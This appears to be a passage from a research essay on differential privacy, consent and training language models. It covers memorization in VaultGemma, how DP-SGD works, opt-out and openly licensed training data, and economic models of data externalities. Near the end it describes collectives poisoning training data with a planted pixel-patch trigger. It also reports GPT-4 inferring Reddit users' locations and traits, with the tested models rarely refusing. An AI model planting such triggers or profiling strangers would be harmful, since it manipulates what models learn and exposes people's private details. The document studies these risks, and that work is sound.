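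The guarantee is much weaker for text that repeats. The VaultGemma team included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. If the phone number appears in seven sequences, the ceiling rises to about 0.12%, and with ten it rises to about 50%. The experiment is most useful for text that repeats so often that the theorem no longer protects anyone. Encouragingly, the repeated documents in the sample produced no matches, but a random sample may contain few passages that recur hundreds of times. A more demanding test would deliberately include such passages, as Cooper and colleagues did when they added popular books to their random selection.

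Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could apply differential privacy to web data in a principled way, partly because a person's name and phone number may appear on several pages.

Facts can also recur in different words. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) proposes that personal data in a model should include any fact about a person that someone could recover from it, however the model phrases it. If twenty people mention Alice's divorce in different words, a model could learn that she is divorced without memorizing any of their sentences, and a test that compares 50 tokens with the original would not detect this.

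DP hides rare information, whether or not it is sensitive. Niloofar Mireshghallah (2024), a co-author of Brown's privacy paper discussed earlier, gives a medical example in the lecture slides *Differential Privacy: What it is, What it is not*. Two patients' notes say that the hospital's only CT scanner is broken. A model trained with DP may learn this because it appears twice, although it could help someone identify the hospital. A third note says that a lumbar puncture requires local anaesthesia. This fact is harmless and useful, but the model may not learn it because it appears only once.

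The VaultGemma test might also have missed passages that other tests would find. A similar method caught only 3.5% of known cases in ChatGPT, but that result is probably a poor guide here because VaultGemma has not been trained as a chatbot. Prompt length is a more serious concern. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama models up to 800 tokens of a book instead of 50, they found more memorized passages. VaultGemma's weights are public, so other researchers can try longer prompts.

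### Inferring facts from new text

A model can expose someone without having memorized anything about them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The user had never mentioned Melbourne, but GPT-4 inferred that they lived there from the hook turn, an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in that city.

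The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. They asked nine models to infer the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8%, and least accurate on income, at 62.5%. The researchers estimate that the models did this at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers.

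These numbers would be lower for a typical user. The comments came from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and the researchers scored only attributes they felt fairly certain about, about two per profile. The labels are also the researchers' own judgements, which nobody checked with the users. Still, someone who wants to profile strangers can start with the people who reveal the most.

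The researchers looked for signs that GPT-4 had simply memorized these users and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Such checks can miss memorized text, as the experience with ChatGPT shows, but a second experiment makes memorization an unlikely explanation. In that experiment, a chatbot tried to draw personal details out of simulated users. The researchers had invented the users' profiles, so no model could have memorized them, and had told the users not to reveal the details. The chatbot still guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

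Removing obvious clues offers only limited protection. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55% after a commercial tool deleted place names, ages, organizations and similar details from the Reddit comments, which still contained slang and mentions of local habits. Later research covers systems that do more than read text. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) is about the privacy risks of AI agents, and *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes how researchers recovered private information from an agent's stored memory of earlier interactions.

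Training with DP does almost nothing to prevent these inferences. GPT-4 would know what a hook turn is even if the Melbourne driver's old comments weren't in its training data, because many other people have written about it. The driver is in the same position as Mary the smoker, whose insurer learned about her from a study of other people. A model trained with DP might well make worse guesses. In the Reddit experiment, Llama 2 got 51% right with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion, so weaker models infer less. But that protection would shrink as private training improved.

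Winograd (2023), in *Loose-Lipped Large Language Models Spill Your Secrets*, argues on similar grounds that DP addresses leaked training data but not the wider privacy harms of language models, since information need not be memorized to be harmful. Someone who objects because of harm therefore has to say which harm she means. Extraction tests measure the risk that a chatbot will recite her phone number, and DP can reduce that risk. But if she is worried that a stranger may paste her posts into a chatbot and ask where she lives, she needs some other protection, such as a chatbot that refuses to answer, and the models that Staab and colleagues tested rarely refused.

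Inference also bears on the collective objection. GPT-4 could place the driver in Melbourne because people there and elsewhere had written about the city's roads. As with Target's pregnant customers, no single Melburnian could have prevented the inference by refusing consent.

### Memorization and permission

Meta trained Llama on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* and J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter*, taking both from Books3. The model can recite nearly all of Rowling's book and almost none of Kadrey's. Rowling would therefore have a much stronger case than Kadrey for complaining that readers can get her book from the model without paying. But the difference in memorization doesn't affect the objection that Meta used the books without asking for consent, which Kadrey has as much reason to make as Rowling would.

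A writer can't reliably learn from extraction tests whether a developer used her work. If the blogger with the robots.txt file finds that a model can't continue any of her posts, the developer may have respected her file, or may have trained on everything she wrote without the model memorizing it. A more sensitive method, membership inference, looks for other signs that a text was in the training data, such as the model predicting it with unusual confidence. But Morris and colleagues predict from their experiments that most modern language models are trained on too much data for this to work reliably on an average passage. So even without DP, the blogger usually couldn't find out from the model whether it was trained on her posts.

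If the model does recite one of her posts at length, she has good evidence that the developer trained on a copy of it, but she still doesn't know which copy. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not learned from whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could complete four short stretches of it, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. It had almost certainly learned these from other sources. A developer could likewise have obeyed the blogger's file and picked up her post from someone who had quoted it.

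Memorization makes one part of consent harder to honour: the ability to change one's mind. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce pages that their owners had since taken off the web. A person who deletes an embarrassing post would reasonably expect it to become harder to find, but a model that can reproduce the post keeps it available. A strong DP guarantee that covered every copy of the post would make such reproduction very unlikely. The developer would still have used the post, but deleting it would achieve most of what its author wanted.

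## Experiments on the cost of private training and of training with permission

A developer who wants to meet these objections has two main options. It can train on everything it has scraped and use DP to limit the influence of each piece, or it can leave out the text it has no permission to use. Both options can make the model worse, and how much worse bears on the consent objection. If leaving people out would ruin the model while DP did little harm, the developer could tell the blogger with the robots.txt file that DP was the best it could reasonably offer her. It could not defend itself this way if the model would perform nearly as well without text like hers.

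### How DP-SGD works

Developers normally train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each training example in a batch, the computer calculates a gradient, which is a list of small adjustments, one per parameter, that would make the model predict that example better. It averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters and moves on to the next batch. SGD doesn't limit how much a single example can change the model. A strange post can have a much larger gradient than an ordinary one, and so change the model more.

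Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016 to limit that pull. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set it out beside ordinary SGD. Each step goes like this:

1. Choose a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
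4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution to the total for every parameter, and divide by the batch size.
5. Adjust the parameters.

If gᵢ is the gradient of example i and B is the batch size, the noisy average is

(1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

Suppose C is 1 and the blogger's post has a gradient of length 5. Clipping shrinks the gradient to length 1, so adding or removing her post changes the total by at most 1. Noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier, hides a change of that size. A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε and δ for the whole run from σ, the number of steps and the chance that a given example is in a batch.

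The noise depends on the clipping limit, not the batch size, so averaging over a bigger batch reduces it. Google trained VaultGemma with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences. After averaging, the noise in each parameter is only about a millionth of the clipping limit, but the combined noise across the model's billion parameters has a length of about 4% of the limit. With a batch of 1,024 and the same multiplier, that length would be about 19 times the limit, while the average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than the limit. A smaller batch would allow a somewhat lower multiplier, since each sequence would come up less often, but not the roughly 500 times lower multiplier needed to offset the smaller batch.

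Clipping also slows training, because the computer has to handle each example's gradient separately. Bao and Bindschaedler report that each pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long.

### VaultGemma

For each update to the model, each of Google's 2,048 chips processed 64 batches of four sequences. Over 100,000 updates, this came to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the training data. Developers who train without DP often follow a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the same amount of computing could have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters instead of one billion.

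In return, *VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, counting repeated sequences separately. The team packed short documents together and split long ones, so a long post by the blogger may fill several sequences. They chose short sequences to save computing power and allow larger batches. This helped the model, but it also means that the guarantee for each sequence covers less of a person's writing.

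The δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, which is nearly 13 billion, and that is higher than a useful δ should be. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because with the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD, outcomes that break the e^ε limit mostly break it by a little. A reader can't tell this from ε and δ alone and has to know which algorithm produced them.

The VaultGemma team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

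| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easy school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, where it scores little more than a quarter as high. This is as one would expect, since the method limits what a model can learn from any one text and many trivia answers appear in few places.

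DP is probably not responsible for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. Gemma 3 has newer training methods and different data, and Google has not published an otherwise identical version of VaultGemma trained without clipping and noise. The comparison with GPT-2 understates the effect of DP, because VaultGemma only roughly matched the older model despite having far more data and several years of better engineering.

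### Why private models stay small

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how a developer should train a model with a given amount of computing power, data and privacy loss. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, then used the results to predict how well other combinations would do. Their models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one, but Google's VaultGemma team adapted the method and predicted its own model's training error to within 1%.

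Adding noise changes the best use of computing power. Without DP, the best model for a budget of 10²² operations has about 10 billion parameters. With DP, it has about 100 million, and the developer should spend the rest of the budget on larger batches and more training. Noise also lowers the point beyond which extra computing power helps little. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations. Even when the guarantee was relaxed to ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection, training behaved more like training at ε = 1 than like training without noise.

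More data helps because it lets a developer use larger batches without sampling each person's data more often. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, with an ε of about 10. VaultGemma achieved a lower ε at that size partly because its guarantee protects each sequence rather than each person. The web has many more sequences than people, so a guarantee for each person would be harder to achieve.

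Training with DP gives a developer a stronger reason than usual to collect data from as many people as possible, because each person's data is easier to hide in a larger dataset. This incentive is in tension with respecting refusals, since each refusal shrinks the dataset.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that some of the accuracy lost in private training comes from the way DP is defined. They consider one pass through the data, divided into M updates. If the noise multiplier is below 1/√(2 ln M), an adversary who sees every noisy update can tell fairly well whether a particular record was in the data. With 100,000 updates, this threshold is about 0.21. Below it, the adversary can keep the rates of false alarms and misses both at or below 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. Raising M to a trillion lowers the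 threshold only to 0.13.

VaultGemma's noise multiplier is well above the theorem's threshold, and its enormous batches reduce the effect of the noise, so the theorem doesn't count against it. The theorem is a bigger problem for developers who can't afford such batches. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at the threshold was already enough to reduce accuracy substantially. They attribute the limit to the assumption that the adversary sees every update, when outsiders normally see only the finished model. A definition that assumes a less powerful adversary might need less noise, but its privacy guarantee would also be weaker.

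They also point out that most developers shuffle their data into fixed batches and then report ε as if they had sampled each batch at random, although shuffling can give weaker privacy. The VaultGemma team closely approximated random sampling, so its reported ε is more trustworthy than most.

VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model trained entirely with DP when Google released it in 2025, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first billion-parameter model trained from scratch with DP. Better algorithms may narrow the gap between private and ordinary training, but reported gains need checking. Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 recent techniques for private training on image tasks and reproduced the original results of all 11, but only seven fully achieved the claimed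 improvement on other datasets or with other kinds of model.

### Rare facts

Krithika Ramesh, Pillutla and colleagues found that when a private model has failed to learn a fact, it tends to make something up instead of saying nothing. They took GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters whose training data ends in 2020, and trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Most were a random sample, but 124 were on AI topics, such as DeepSeek, that mostly didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then gave the model a title and had it write the article. A second language model split the result into separate claims and checked them against the real article.

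Without DP, 37.7% of the claims on AI topics were correct. This fell to 33.8% with ε = 16 and to 31.6% with ε = 8. Only the drop at ε = 8 is too large to be explained by chance. The original GPT-J, which had not been trained on these articles, scored 32.9%, so training on them at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain in accuracy. On science topics, where GPT-J's original training had covered some of the background, the scores fell less, from 56.1% without DP to 53.5% at ε = 8.

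The second model sometimes misjudges claims, so five computer science students checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. Among the better articles, the share of claims supported by the source fell from 54% without DP to 32% at ε = 16. This drop is larger than in the automatic scores, but the sample was small.

VaultGemma shows the same weakness. It scored 43.2% on the AI topics, compared with 49.4% for a Gemma 2 model with the same mixture of training data and about twice as many parameters. It scored 39.5% on the science topics, about the same as GPT-2, which predates those articles.

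A likely cause is that noise makes a model's predictions of the next word less certain. Pillutla and colleagues found that their private models spread probability over more words, including wrong ones. This matters for people like Fernando, who got calls meant for cosmetic clinics. A private model is less likely to output a phone number it has memorized, but it may be more likely to generate a false one, which could send callers to somebody else.

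The same researchers tested how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, with up to 60 repetitions in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them. These thresholds come from a tiny dataset, where noise does much more damage than in a run the size of VaultGemma's, and VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2. Still, stronger privacy clearly makes rare facts harder to learn.

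In 2020, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason to expect this. In many kinds of data, a few common types make up much of the total, and many rare types make up much of the rest. For example, a program that learns to name birds from photographs may have only one photograph labeled as a particular species. It can't distinguish a mistake that will never matter again from the only example of a rare bird that users will ask about. If it ignores all such pictures, it will get the rare birds wrong, so to be as accurate as possible it has to memorize the label of each one, including the mistakes.

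A strongly private program can't learn about a rare bird from a single photograph, because it has to give nearly the same answer about the bird whether or not that photograph was in its training data. So if a tenth of users' questions depend on examples that appear only once in the training data, better engineering alone will not let the program answer them reliably.

Feldman's argument has limits. It is about learning the right label, which doesn't require the ability to recite a whole passage. A chatbot that searches the web can also look up rare facts instead of memorizing them. The argument hardly applies to common knowledge, which a private model can learn from the many people who have written about it. A model trained with DP mostly loses what only one person could have taught it. It can learn very little of the blogger's village dialect if she is the only person to have recorded it,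 but if she writes about football, it can learn football from her and everyone else, whether or not they agreed.

### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

Most work on private language models avoids much of this drawback by splitting training into two stages. The developer starts with a model that someone has already trained on public web data without DP (pretraining), then uses DP only for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on sensitive data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, for example, uses this method to fine-tune a code-completion model on a company's private code. The model can already write code before fine-tuning, so the noise that DP adds does less damage.

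Pretraining on web data before training with DP works very well on standard tests. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives figures for ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Programs trained on ImageNet alone reached about 39% accuracy with ε = 8, compared with at least 86.7% without DP. After pretraining on 4 billion web images, a program reached 86.8% with a much stronger privacy guarantee, ε = 1.

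Tramèr and colleagues mainly object that the guarantee covers only the second stage, fine-tuning. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. Peter W., based on a real man whose contact details GPT-2 had memorized, types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully say it kept its promise, because his number was in the web data and not in the messages. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy him.

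Private fine-tuning doesn't remove what a model learned in the public stage either. Pillutla and colleagues found no significant change in GPT-J's knowledge of its original training topics afterward. That is good for accuracy, but it suggests that memorized phone numbers would remain too.

The shortcut gives no privacy guarantee to the people the consent objection is about, those whose writing the developer scraped without asking. The people it does protect are often a company's own customers, whom the company could easily ask. Tramèr and colleagues say that people may put something online for one purpose without agreeing to its use in machine learning, and that some never knew it was online. For example, GPT-2's training data included a transcript of several thousand chat messages on sensitive political and social subjects, and the people who wrote them probably didn't know that anyone had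 published it.

Tramèr and colleagues compare a model repeating published personal information to doxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them where they are easy to find. Doxing can do harm even if every detail was already public, which is a reason to doubt that the harm comes only from whoever first published the information.

They also doubt that the test results will carry over to sensitive data, because much of the "private" data in these tests looks just like the public data. Every category in CIFAR-10, a set of small images, is also in ImageNet, so a program pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize cats and aeroplanes before private training begins. Medical records may resemble the web much less. Later work that they cite found good results on chest X-rays, which weakens this objection. But that work did not compare the results with private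 training from scratch, so it is hard to say how much the public images helped.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully chosen data instead, including data that people have explicitly agreed to share. In 2022 they called it an open question whether this would work just as well. Several teams have since tested milder versions of the idea.

### Training on permitted text

The mildest version of training with permission leaves out only the sites that have refused. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They removed every page from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the data by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the reduced collection.

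This is the experiment needed to address the consent objection, because the second model was trained without any of the sites that refused, not just without one of them. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with the opted-out pages averaged 42.5% and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. The second model's small lead is not meaningful, because it comes from a single test. On the other nine, the first model averaged slightly higher, 41.4% to 41.1%.

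Fan and colleagues also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers to see what would happen if they all refused permission. The average barely changed, at 42.6%. The researchers think the models learned the news from other sites that had repeated it.

Narrower tests did show some losses. The model trained without the opted-out pages was worse with facts from tables and lists, and more easily misled by altered facts. In a longer run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding the opted-out medical sites back near the end raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. A developer building a medical chatbot would therefore have more reason to seek licences from those publishers than one building a general assistant.

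The same experiment shows that a refusal can have little effect. Before the filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with *New York Times* pages, and 0.267% still did afterwards, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. If the blogger's posts spread in the same way, honouring her robots.txt file would not keep them all out of the training data.

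These models are far too small to show what would happen to a leading chatbot, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The loss in performance may also grow as more sites refuse permission.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss project that applied the same rule at a much larger scale, training models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. If a site's robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team also removed its pages from copies of the web that others had made years earlier. A blogger who first heard about AI training in 2024 could therefore still keep her older posts out of the training data, but not if she changed her mind after the January 2025 cut-off.

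Apertus also limits memorization without DP. Its training uses the Goldfish objective, which skips some of the tokens in each passage when adjusting the model, so the model is never trained to reproduce the whole passage. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, this prevented word-for-word recall even of text that appeared 128 times in training. VaultGemma's guarantee gives no meaningful protection to text repeated that often. But the Goldfish result comes from an experiment, not a proof, and it covers only exact wording, so a model could still learn facts from the text, such as that Alice is divorced.

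The Apertus team reports that its model comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, so a developer can respect refusals and still build a useful 70-billion-parameter model. The team didn't train a second Apertus on the pages it had left out, so we can't tell how much performance the model lost by respecting refusals.

Developers who follow robots.txt still treat silence as permission, and most people who write online don't control a robots.txt file. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They included only text that is in the public domain or has an open licence, which means that the copyright holder allows anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books, court decisions and Wikipedia, and used the Common Pile to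 train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters.

The first Comma model was trained on 1 trillion tokens and averaged 54.7% across 11 tests and test sections, including all the coding ones. Meta's original Llama model, which is the same size and was trained on a similar amount of unlicensed data, averaged 53.4%. Three other comparable models scored between 54.0% and 54.5%.

The second Comma model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 57.4%, between Llama 2 (55.8%) and DeepSeek's comparable model (58.8%). Comma does well on coding and academic knowledge. It does worse on HellaSwag, probably because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials, which people rarely put under an open licence.

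Those rivals date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3%. A developer limited to open licences can't easily match that amount of training data. After filtering, the Common Pile holds less than half a trillion tokens, and the second Comma model already repeated some of the Common Pile's sources up to 16 times.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, training identical small models on different collections of text. The model trained on the licensed text averaged 40.8% across seven tests, while the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of scraped web pages, averaged 43.7%. On this evidence, switching from good scraped data to licensed data lowers scores modestly.

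An open licence is not quite the same as consent to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one may never have had language models in mind. The Common Pile includes logs of Ubuntu's public chat channels going back to 2004, when hardly anyone could have had such models in mind. Many open licences require users to credit the author, but nobody yet has a reliable way to trace a model's answer to the texts behind it. Copyright permission also comes from the text's owner, who may not be the person it describes. A court decision in the public domain can still contain details of somebody's divorce.

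### Comparing the costs

HellaSwag is one of several tests that the researchers behind VaultGemma, the opt-out study and the Common Pile all used, so it allows a rough comparison of the three approaches:

| What the developer limited | Score with the limit | Score without it | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of each sequence (*VaultGemma*) | 39.1% | 61.0% (Gemma 3 1B) | Training methods and data |
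| Pages from sites that refused (Fan and colleagues) | 42.0% | 42.0% | Nothing |
| Text without an open licence (Kandpal and colleagues) | 39.9% | 48.2% (FineWeb) | Nothing |

The gaps within each row are more informative than the scores, because the models differ in size and amount of training. HellaSwag is also unusually hard for models trained on the Common Pile. On SIQA, a test of social common sense, the gaps are much smaller but fall in the same order. VaultGemma is 3.1 points behind Gemma 3, the model trained on licensed text is 0.9 points behind the FineWeb one, and the model trained without the sites that refused shows no loss. VaultGemma's gap is the largest but also the least certain, since Gemma 3 had other advantages.

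Even so, the performance loss from DP is unlikely to be just an artifact of comparison with a strong model. Fan and colleagues' model, trained without the opted-out pages, scored 69.1% on ARC-E, against VaultGemma's 51.8%. It had 1.5 times as many parameters as VaultGemma but processed only about one five-hundredth as many tokens. Differences in data and in how the researchers ran the test could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

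At the sizes tested so far, leaving out the sites that refused barely reduced models' general ability, while private training reduced it a great deal. A developer therefore can't easily defend DP as a way to avoid the loss of ability that would come from respecting refusals. A developer who trains with DP on the blogger's posts anyway gets a less capable model and still hasn't done what she asked. The argument is weaker against a developer who would need everyone's active permission, because nobody has tested that requirement on ordinary web writing at scale. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a training dataset, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

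Permission and DP also solve different problems, so cost is not the only reason to choose between them. Permission does not protect Fernando if his number is on an openly licensed page that someone else wrote. DP could protect him if the number appeared only once or twice. A developer could therefore use both, training on permitted text and adding DP to protect the people mentioned in it.

Combining private training with permission would probably have greater drawbacks than either method alone. Private training needs very many separate examples, and asking permission reduces the number available. The filtered Common Pile has about one twenty-eighth as many tokens as VaultGemma's training data. Training a private version of Comma would require many more passes through the same text or smaller batches, and McKenna and colleagues' results suggest that this would lead to a weaker privacy guarantee,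 a weaker model, or both.

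## Models and simulations of what groups gain or lose

Economists have used mathematical models to study who gains and who loses when many people's data goes into the same system, which comparing a private model with a permitted one does not show. Some of their results raise problems for differential privacy. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* that differential privacy can leave the people in a dataset collectively worse off.

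Kasy starts from a conflict between the aims of data collectors and those of the people in the data. A collector wants people to have no reason to withhold their data, and DP serves that aim well because sharing then has almost no consequences for the person who shares. The people in the data, as a group, want assurance that nobody will use the combined results against them, which DP does not provide.

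### The job seekers

In Kasy's hypothetical example, employers want to screen out applicants who will have children or look after elderly relatives, so applicants keep their plans to themselves. Then somebody collects information about those plans through a differentially private mechanism. No applicant runs a risk by answering, so everyone answers. Employers learn how the plans relate to facts they can already see, and use that to predict which applicants will have children or look after relatives.

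Let Yᵢ be the sensitive outcome for applicant i, here whether they will have care duties, and let Xᵢ be a list of their public features. The employer estimates a list of coefficients β and predicts

Ŷᵢ = Xᵢ · β.

DP limits what anyone can learn about Yᵢ from applicant i's own answer, but it does not hide β, which describes a pattern across all the applicants. If the public features predict care duties well, then Ŷᵢ ≈ Yᵢ, and the employer learns roughly what each applicant wanted to hide.

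Suppose 100,000 applicants answer the survey, and 40,000 of them have recently moved to the suburbs. Of those who moved, 60% expect to have care duties, against 10% of the rest. The prediction is then 0.6 for anyone who has moved and 0.1 for everyone else. The survey's operator adds noise to the four counts behind these percentages before publishing them. The noise typically shifts each count by about 10, which gives an ε of 0.1. It changes the 60% figure by a few hundredths of a percentage point, while one applicant's answer changes that figure by at most 0.0025 percentage points.

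If the employer stops interviewing people who have moved to the suburbs, it shuts out 24,000 future carers and 16,000 people with no such plans. That includes applicants who refused to take part. Refusing in large numbers would hardly have helped them. If 99% of the suburban applicants had refused and the other 400 were typical, the employer's estimate would have been off by only about three points.

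Economists call this a data externality because one person's shared data affects other people by improving predictions about them. Kasy compares it to carbon emissions. One driver's emissions barely change the climate, but everyone's together may be catastrophic. Offering people DP is then like subsidizing emissions to make up for the harms of climate change, because each person is better off accepting but the total harm grows.

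The comparison fits a survey better than scraping. A developer who copies a blog doesn't need to reassure the blogger, so DP can't cause harm by making her more willing to share. It might still cause harm by reassuring somebody else, such as a hospital that holds patients' notes or the owner of a forum.

Job seekers as a whole may not lose, either. If the employer has the same number of vacancies with or without the survey, every interview that a future parent loses goes to another applicant. Carers and people mistaken for carers would lose from the survey, while some other job seekers would gain. Most people would call that unfair, but their complaint would be about who bears the loss.

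### Selling data that others have already revealed

Asking each person's permission doesn't remove the problem. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that offers to buy data from two users whose characteristics are closely correlated. Call them Ann and Beth, and suppose the correlation is 0.9. Each woman's data then reduces the platform's average squared error in estimating the other's characteristics by 0.9², or 81%. Full information about either woman is worth $100 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at $50 and Beth hers at $300.

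If Ann sells her data, Beth loses 81% of her privacy, worth $243, and nobody pays her for it. She has only 19% left to protect, so she will sell her own data for $57. Likewise, if Beth sells, Ann has only 19% of her privacy left to protect and will accept $9.50 for her data. The platform pays a total of $66.50 for information that is worth $200 to it, and the two women lose privacy worth $350.

Both agreed to the price, but together they would have been $283.50 better off if neither had sold. This result depends on each woman expecting the other to sell, and on Beth valuing her privacy so highly. If she had valued it at $100 or less, the sale would have created more value than it destroyed, although the platform would still have kept most of the gain.

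So a person who gives up data for almost nothing may care a great deal about privacy but have little left to protect. In *Privacy and personal data collection with information externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) find that a monopolist collects too much data even when consumers must consent and fully understand the consequences. In *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality*, Liu, Sockin and Xiong reach a similar result for people with poor self-control, whom platforms can target with temptations. A right to opt out cannot fully protect these people, because other people's data helps reveal their weakness. Individual consent therefore leaves much the same gap as DP in answering the collective objection.

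Acemoglu and colleagues consider several remedies. Taxes set separately for each person could in theory correct the prices but would be impractical. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. They also propose "decorrelation", in which an intermediary removes from each person's data whatever predicts other people. In the example, it could subtract 0.9 times Beth's data from Ann's. The platform would learn nothing about Beth from the remainder, but it would learn 19% of what it wanted to know about Ann.

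This is almost the reverse of DP, which hides what is specific to Ann and lets through what she has in common with Beth. It would also be a strange way to train a language model, since the developer mostly wants what people's writing has in common.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) shows that the externality can also be good for people. Search engines and traffic apps work because each user benefits from what others have done. In the paper's model, a broker buys information from consumers about what they would pay for a product, then shares it with the seller and with other consumers. If the consumers have similar tastes and already know what they like, the data mainly helps the seller charge them more. If their tastes differ but they have all been misled in the same way, pooling the data helps them discover the mistake. A profit-seeking broker may trade too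 much data in the first case and too little in the second.

The broker pays each consumer only for how much her own disclosure affects her. As more people join, each contribution adds less and the individual payments shrink, and the total payment may shrink too. This happens even when the broker collects only anonymous data.

### Trying to change a private model together

If one person's data carries so little weight, people might do better to act together. For example, job applicants could all put the same formatting tag in their CVs so that a recruiter's software learns to associate it with a skill employers want. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested how well it works when a model is trained with DP-SGD.

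The researchers used four datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs, CVs and a bank's marketing records. In the digits experiment, the collective changed a two-by-two patch of pixels in the corner of each of its images and relabelled the images as 8s. The researchers then put the patch on new images and counted how many the trained model classified as 8s. They varied the collective's share of the data to find the critical mass, the smallest share with which the collective would almost always succeed. They trained models both without differential privacy and with it, using ε between 1 and 15 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

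The critical mass rose as the privacy guarantee became stronger. In a simple illustration where a collective controls 10% of the data, ordinary training shifts the model towards the planted signal, while DP-SGD largely prevents this shift.

Their theorem helps to explain why. Suppose the collective wants to move the model to a particular set of parameters. After many updates, the part of the theorem's limit on the remaining distance that comes from noise is roughly

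σC√d / (αξB),

where σ is the noise multiplier, C the clipping limit, d the number of parameters, α the collective's share of the data, ξ the strength of its pull and B the batch size. If nothing else changes, a developer who doubles the noise forces the collective to double its share to keep the same limit. The theorem is generous to the collective, which may choose new data at every update. It also shows only how well the collective can be sure of doing, so a weak limit does not prove that it will fail. The evidence that it does worse comes from the experiments.

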